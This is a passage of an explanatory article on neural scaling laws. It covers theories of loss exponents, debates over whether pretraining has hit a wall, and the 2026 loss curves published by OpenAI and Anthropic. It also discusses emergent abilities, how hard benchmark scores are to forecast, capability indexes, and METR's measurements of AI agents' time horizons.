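One explanation involves a milder form of the curse of dimensionality. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. If the surface has d dimensions and a network with N parameters divides it into about N patches, each patch has a width of about N^(−1/d). If the network approximates the right answer within each patch with a linear function, its error is proportional to the width squared. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

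On this account, an exponent of 0.34 implies a surface of about 12 dimensions, and Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53. Both numbers of dimensions are modest, which would explain why networks learn at all. But the two estimates are for much the same kind of text and differ mainly because only one of the fits includes a floor on the error, so it is hard to check the theory against the exponent alone.

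Eric Michaud and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), assume that a model learns many separate pieces of knowledge, the most useful first. It learns common grammar, which helps with almost every sentence, before the name of a minor river, which helps with very few. If the usefulness of the kth piece is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), a model that knows the first n pieces exceeds the lowest achievable loss by an amount proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.34, knowing ten times as many pieces reduces that excess to 46% of its previous value. On this account, returns diminish because the remaining knowledge is rarely needed, even if the network has no defect.

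*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives the exponents for data and parameters from the mixture of tasks in the training data. It uses ν for how quickly the correlations that the tasks share weaken from the strongest pattern to the weakest, and μ for how much of what helps prediction is in the strongest patterns. The exponent for data is (μ − 1)/ν, and the exponent for parameters is (μ − 1)/(d(ν + 1)), where d is the overhead of the network's design. The loss falls faster when more of the useful signal is in a few strong patterns.

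If d is at least 1, this theory requires a smaller exponent for parameters than for data. The corrected Chinchilla constants satisfy this condition, unlike the original ones, but by less than the uncertainty of the fit. Majumdar's formula also differs from Hoffmann's in using the larger of the two penalties instead of their sum. Adding parameters to a model with too little training text would then barely reduce its error. Majumdar derives Hoffmann's version as a special case in which a developer keeps model size and data in balance.

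In Majumdar's account, the floor is the uncertainty that remains because the text so far doesn't contain the necessary information. No model can predict a stranger's name from the words "Hello, I'm". More context, such as a longer document or search results, can therefore lower the floor. The floor also needn't limit the quality of a model's work. Many different programs pass the same tests, so a model can write a correct one even if it can't predict which variable names a particular programmer chose.

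None of these explanations yet lets anyone calculate the exponent for a new kind of model in advance. Each derives it from another quantity, such as the dimension of a surface or the rarity of facts, which someone still has to measure. Majumdar, for instance, obtains a power law for the loss by assuming one for the correlations. In all of the explanations, the slope depends mainly on the data, which fits Hestness's finding that better designs shifted the curve without making it steeper.

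### Claims that pretraining has hit a wall

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted "there is no wall". Outsiders could not check either claim because the leading labs no longer published their models' prediction errors.

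Peter Coveney of University College London and Sauro Succi of the Italian Institute of Technology make a more theoretical argument in *The Wall Confronting Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that the low exponents of the fitted laws make it intractable, by any reasonable measure, to raise the reliability of language models to the standard of scientific work. When a scientist averages random samples, the error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, the same reduction would take 10²⁰ times the compute.

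This calculation is correct for one quantity, the loss, under one training recipe. But the loss over ordinary text consists largely of uncertainty about wording, and fitting an exponent to the whole loss counts that uncertainty as error. Loss also differs from the reliability of a scientific answer. A model that runs a program to do a sum gets the right digits even if its loss on web pages hasn't changed. The calculation also assumes that developers can only add compute, when they can also change the data and the method.

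Coveney and Succi suspect a deeper cause, which is that neural networks turn bell-shaped random inputs into outputs in which extreme values are far more common. They suggest that this source of learning power is also likely to make errors pile up, but they don't prove it. They also rely on a theorem by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo that any sufficiently large database contains correlations that are there only because of its size. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't follow that training gives those correlations much weight. A model that relied on them would do badly on new text, where they don't hold, which is why researchers measure the loss on new text. Coveney and Succi think that future research could avoid the wall by paying more attention to the structure of problems.

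Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its latest five-yearly report on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarises the argument of its 12-person panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but argues that new, high-quality data is now running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

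That is an argument about supply and price, and it could hold even if the loss curve never bends. The headline's "running out of road" suggests something stronger. The panel also included the warning "This report will be out of date by the time you read it". OpenAI published its losses 12 days later.

### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pachocki released the figures on 22 November 2026 as part of a proposal that AI companies use loss to set shared safety limits. They cover OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards, tested, after pretraining, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models hadn't seen in training. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report,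 gives many of the individual values.

| Company | Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
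| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

All of these are far below Chinchilla's supposed floor, but they don't contradict it, because every text has its own floor and code is much more predictable than ordinary web pages. The two companies also used different texts, so Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models predict better.

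The 2024 reports were partly right, because OpenAI's loss hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning models. The exception was Orion, the model that prompted the 2024 reports, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5. It was larger than GPT-4 and its loss was 0.034 lower, so more scale had worked, but the gain was small enough to disappoint people. Starting with GPT-5.3, the loss fell quickly, which shows that whatever kept it from falling much before 2026 was not a permanent limit of pretraining.

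METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated how sharp the change was by fitting two straight lines to the OpenAI data, leaving out the unreleased model (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. METR's wider range is four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to a Swedish news summary (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

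The ratio is uncertain partly because a straight line fits the earlier years poorly. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 in the two years from GPT-4 to o3. Starting the line at GPT-4 would make it flatter before 2026 and so make the ratio larger.

Anthropic's curve bends much less. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by 0.063 in about three years, or 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. Techkoll reports that METR also finds the speed-up less clear at Anthropic, and thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

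### Whether the sudden fall is real

One weak point in OpenAI's measurements is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to one with about 200,000. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, each of which carries more information. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer produces 950 tokens and a new model predicts the file exactly as well, its average loss is 910/950, or about 0.96, which makes it look worse than GPT-4 even though it isn't.

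An uncorrected tokenizer change could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It wouldn't by itself explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again with the opposite effect. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the problem.

The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. All the models were tested on the same sample, so luck in choosing it affects the comparison less than it does any single value. But a small sample from one company's code could still be unrepresentative. If newer training data happened to include more code in a similar style, loss on the sample would fall faster than loss on other text.

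Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible. Anthropic's figures make it less likely that pretraining progress in 2026 is an illusion, because they come from a different company and a different text, but they offer little support for the sevenfold acceleration.

Another puzzle, which METR has pointed out, is that two indexes that combine results from many tests, Epoch's Capabilities Index and METR's own, show no break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for instance in a long chain of thought. Better use of output tokens can raise test scores while the loss stays almost the same, and both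 indexes let models write at length. At OpenAI, the balance between these two kinds of progress has changed over time.

This fits the history fairly well, because o3 was a much better reasoner than GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. But the indexes would rise steadily throughout only if the gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, or if a given drop in loss now adds less to the scores than it used to. The note presents the idea only as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

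### A curve against time is not a law against compute

Both companies' charts have the date on the horizontal axis. Between two points, a company may have used more compute, found better text, improved the network or done all three. But Chinchilla's formula covers only the effect of adding parameters and text while everything else stays the same.

The other changes are large. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less. Those models therefore used at most about five times the compute usually estimated for GPT-4, from early 2023, and about 170 times Chinchilla's. With the 2022 recipe, 170 times as much compute would cut the reducible loss by a little more than half. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so fast that the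 compute of a single training run no longer indicates what a model can do. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the gains from better text and better model designs separately. They took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each. Better text matched the effect of using 12 times as much compute, and better designs matched the effect of using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the combined factor is about 44.

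They couldn't compare the models by loss, because any collection of text favours models trained on similar text, so they used ten fairly easy sets of test questions. Their largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and the gains may differ at full scale. Still, improvements of this size are big enough on their own to bend a curve plotted against time.

The same distinction offers a simple explanation for why OpenAI's curve stayed flat for years and then fell suddenly. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then caught up all at once by fixing its pretraining problems, applying a backlog of ordinary improvements and then using spare computing capacity for a few larger runs in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of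 research coming to fruition together. The model dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when the curve bends. gw doesn't claim this explanation is certain but considers it the default and thinks METR should have included it.

Mowshowitz reads the same chart as further evidence that AI progress is speeding up and will probably continue to. Anthropic's steadier curve fits gw's explanation better, since a company without a two-year gap would have had less to catch up on. If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should soon fall more slowly again once it has done so, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep the loss falling at roughly the 2026 rate.

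Neither reading requires the law to have changed. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help, but it would still mix old recipes with new ones. OpenAI reported a proper test in 2023. Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company fitted a power law with a floor to much smaller models built in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code.

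## Whether lower prediction error brings success on tasks

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from much smaller models, but people want a model to do tasks such as passing an exam or fixing a program. Scores on such tasks can stay flat, rise sharply or even fall while the loss declines smoothly, so a flat score is weak evidence that scale has stopped helping.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

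In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters.

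One of their examples shows how a flat score can mislead. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both scored no better than chance, and GPT-3's developers suggested that reading text only from left to right might be the reason for its result. Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right but was trained with about five times as much compute as Chinchilla, later scored above chance.

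Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from how answers are scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first.

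Suppose a model must exactly match the right answer to a sum, which is ten tokens long, and it picks each token according to its probabilities. A sum has only one right answer, so its irreducible loss is zero. Suppose also that the loss halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, as the reducible loss does in the original Chinchilla formula. If the loss per token is L, the chance of getting one token right is e^(−L), and the chance of getting all ten right is e^(−10L).

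| Compute, relative to the first model | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 37% | 3.7 | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.500 | 61% | 6.1 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 78% | 7.8 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 8.8 | 29% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.063 | 94% | 9.4 | 54% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.031 | 97% | 9.7 | 73% |

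On a test of 50 such sums, the first two models would usually both score zero, although the second gets far more of each answer right. The test score alone would show no gain from the first hundredfold increase in compute and large gains from the next two. The average number of tokens right improves fastest at the start.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens a model would have to change to reach the right answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they still required an exact match but used far more questions, even the smaller models scored slightly above zero. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image networks by counting each output as either a success or a failure.

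Scoring explains many of the jumps, but the jumps can still matter. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so for some purposes exact matching is the right measure and the ability really does arrive late. Scoring also doesn't explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

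### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to forecast, even though the answer can be a single token. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the incorrect answer choices.

A language model spreads its probability over every token in its vocabulary, not just the options in a multiple-choice question. To score the question, a program takes the probabilities of the listed options, rescales them to add up to 100%, and marks the model right if the correct option has the largest share. Suppose a small model gives 2% to the correct option and 1%, 0.5% and 0.5% to the others. The correct option has half of the total, so the model is marked right. If a larger model gives 4% to the correct option but 5% to a wrong one,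 it has a lower loss on the correct answer but is marked wrong.

A model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still get the question wrong. If the question is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned a little geography will raise the probability of both Canberra and Sydney, but Sydney may rise faster because people write about it more. A model that has learned more will settle on Canberra. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale, which the usual scaling laws don't cover.

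Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this reduces predictability, using five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated how closely the score tracked training compute, on a scale where 1 means that more compute always brings a higher score. In a set of school science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer, but only 40% did when the score was the right option's share of the probability given to the listed options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the link further. Other tests showed a similar pattern.

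Partial credit doesn't solve this problem. The Brier score changes gradually because it measures how far a model's shares are from 100% for the right option and zero for the rest. But it tracked compute about as poorly as the shares themselves did. Following the 2023 advice to choose a smoother scoring rule can therefore remove an artificial jump without making the score easy to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues think it may be possible to fit scaling laws for the wrong options too.

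### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 a group of researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with a $250,000 prize pool for finding tasks on which larger models do worse. The judges awarded prizes to 11 tasks, all in the lowest prize class. Ian McKenzie and colleagues described the winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

In one task, the model has to write a famous saying with a different last word. Larger models have memorized the saying better, so they are more likely to write the usual ending. In another task, called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth making, given the odds and the result. In the worked examples in the prompt, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. Larger models followed this pattern and judged bets by their results, so they answered wrongly when a good bet lost.

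In both tasks, a larger model is better at something that leads to the wrong answer, such as remembering text or spotting a pattern. A still larger model might do the intended task instead. Jason Wei and colleagues tested this in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* with PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest models in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on the last it improved with size. GPT-4 later answered every question in Hindsight Neglect correctly.

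So declining scores poorly predicted how the next model would do on most of these tasks, even though people had searched specifically for tasks on which models would keep getting worse. But in 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues still found tasks on which reasoning models did worse the longer they reasoned. For example, irrelevant numbers distracted some Claude models from a simple counting question.

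### Forecasting a task score in advance

OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, as well as its loss. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's results on each group by extending the trend from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used the average logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, rather than the pass rate itself, because that average roughly followed a power law. The forecast worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

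The extrapolation succeeded over a thousandfold range, but it depended on leaving out problems that small models almost never solved. Claims about what AI will "never" do are usually about such problems. If no small model solves a problem, the measured pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Few researchers can train their own series of models, so Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto used about a hundred existing ones in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a few underlying abilities accounted for nearly all the differences between models' test scores. Within each family of models, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though some families used compute more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues could predict from weaker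 models where several supposedly sudden abilities would appear. They could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its results on simpler tests.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University reexamined existing results for 46 tasks and found that only 39% improved smoothly and predictably, as a scaling law requires. Scores on the others jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure prediction error, could change the trend completely.

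These findings are compatible because, as Samir Gadre and colleagues reported in 2024, performance on individual tasks can be hard to predict even when the average over dozens of tasks follows a clear trend. An investor deciding whether a larger model will be better in general can put some trust in such a trend, but it gives much less support to a claim that a particular task will or won't be possible at the next size.

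Pachocki has matched levels of loss on OpenAI's code to abilities. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), he puts fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99 and effective chains of thought at about 0.91. He puts major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics below 0.8, and solving one long-standing mathematical problem after another at about 0.76. He expects a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to bring abilities that nobody yet has tests for.

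He wrote the list after the models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Yudkowsky is right about the specific pairings, and the same ignorance counts against any claim that a model with a loss of 0.70 can't do a particular task.

### Very different scores at the same loss

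Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. To compare models across several years, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which launched with nearly 40.

The method resembles the one behind many school exams. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score on the benchmark is

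1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150.

In his December 2026 reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared scores of this kind with the pretraining losses OpenAI had published. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the values.

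| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in capability, a larger capability gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. Faisal also reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, respectively.

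The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the index, which differs little from the public one. Epoch AI puts o3 at about 147 and o1 at 142.7. Kaplan was arguing against using loss as the sole basis for a safety limit, so he had a reason to pick striking examples. But Pachocki accepts the main point. By 杨's account, he acknowledges that a chain of thought can greatly improve a model's results without lowering its loss.

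Reinforcement learning explains much of the gap. It trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, whereas the published losses describe the models before that training. The higher scores also cost more to achieve, because a model that writes thousands of tokens before answering is more expensive to run. Still, the comparison is a clear counterexample to the claim that slow progress in loss must mean slow progress on tasks.

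Kaplan considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. According to Faisal, he treats it as a rough minimum for what a model can do, with no matching maximum. A model can also have a terrible loss for a trivial reason. Ivanov gives the example of a model that could never write the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but might still be brilliant. The example appears in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a study that tried to separate the effect of loss from everything else.

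Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's Epoch score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so a little over half of the progress (margin of error 35% to 75%) didn't depend on lower loss.

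The formula fits well, but the release date stands in for every improvement made over time, so the formula doesn't show which improvements mattered. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the figure leaves out the jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o3. Ivanov also looked into Ord's complaint that OpenAI measured loss only on code, which newer models have trained on more heavily. Measuring loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material gave nearly the same result. Single datasets agreed less reliably, though, and OpenAI's curve is based on one small dataset.

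### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well a system handles puzzles unlike any it has seen. On the first version, GPT-4o scored about 5% and the released o3 about 53%, again at almost the same pretraining loss. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%.

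In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to his review of that model.

OpenAI's loss was also falling quickly in 2026, so better pretraining may have contributed to the rise. But pretraining can't explain the gap of almost 30 points between the two setups, because they used the same model. In March, a critic could have cited a nearly perfect record of failures to argue that language models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game, but that record would have been almost no help in predicting the November results.

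### How the choice of scale bends the curve

Progress can seem to be slowing down or speeding up depending on the units. Suppose five models take the same test, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. The table gives their results in three ways. The index comes from Epoch's formula, with a = 1 and the first model's index set to zero.

| Model | Questions right | Index | Questions answered per mistake |
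|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| B | 73% | 1 | 3.7 |
| C | 88% | 2 | 8.4 |
| D | 95% | 3 | 21 |
| E | 98% | 4 | 56 |

The gains in percentage points shrink from 23 to 3, which makes progress look as if it is stalling. But the index rises by the same amount at each step, and the last step increases the number of questions per mistake by more than all the earlier steps combined. The columns describe the same models, so anyone who reports diminishing returns should specify the measure.

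A percentage score always flattens near 100% because it can't go any higher. The index avoids this, but the spacing between its scores depends on the formula used to calculate them. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same results about as well and keep the models in much the same order, but change the distances between them. The index is therefore better evidence that o3 is stronger than GPT-4o than of how far ahead it is.

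Loss has a similar problem. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the floor, or lowest achievable loss, for OpenAI's code. A drop from 0.75 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.65, but only a ninth if it is 0.30. He thinks that near the floor, a tiny improvement in loss could bring a huge gain in intelligence. That is possible, but nobody can tell how close the models are to the floor without knowing where it is.

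Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of four records and checking how well each curve predicted the later part. The records were the index, a set of mathematics tests, a programming test called WeirdML, and the logarithm of METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete.

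On three of the four, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line. That test allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in slope.

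The three records that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The choice of tests could also exaggerate the acceleration. People tend to write new benchmarks for tasks the latest models can almost do, and since 2024 many have tested mathematics and multi-step reasoning. An index that gains many reasoning tests just as reasoning models arrive will favour those models.

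No measurement scale suits every purpose, but the intended use can narrow the choice. Moving from model D to model E saves someone who checks every answer only about three corrections per hundred questions. If a user instead needs 50 answers in a row to be right, the same change raises the chance of success from about 9% to about 40%, assuming errors are independent.

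## How AI agents' success falls with the length of real work

METR tries to measure, in hours, how long a job an AI agent can do unattended, which test scores and index points don't measure. It gives agents and skilled people the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

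METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest involve looking up a fact, and the longest take a person more than a working day. METR pays professionals to attempt them, typically about four per task (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. For the 29% of tasks without a valid timing, it uses an expert's figure.

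An agent then tries each task about six times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR plots the success rate against the logarithm of human time and fits an S-shaped curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the human time at which the curve gives 80% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so β was about 1.

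The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

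### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the recent growth in time horizon looked faster.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
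| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. But even on the old tasks, growth has been faster in recent years.

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this prediction was much too cautious, because METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That estimate's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

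The tasks had become too easy. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, but only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Small choices in the analysis therefore have a large effect on the estimates. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

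Errors in the human task times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for such errors, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but would not change the growth rate.

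On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

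### A half-life for agents

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a 16-hour task by treating it as two eight-hour ones? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple answer. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given that it hasn't failed yet, is always the same. (A minute here is a minute of human work.) An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Success falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

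S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord suggests a similar cause, which is that a long task has many parts and agents are not very good at recovering from a mistake in one of them.

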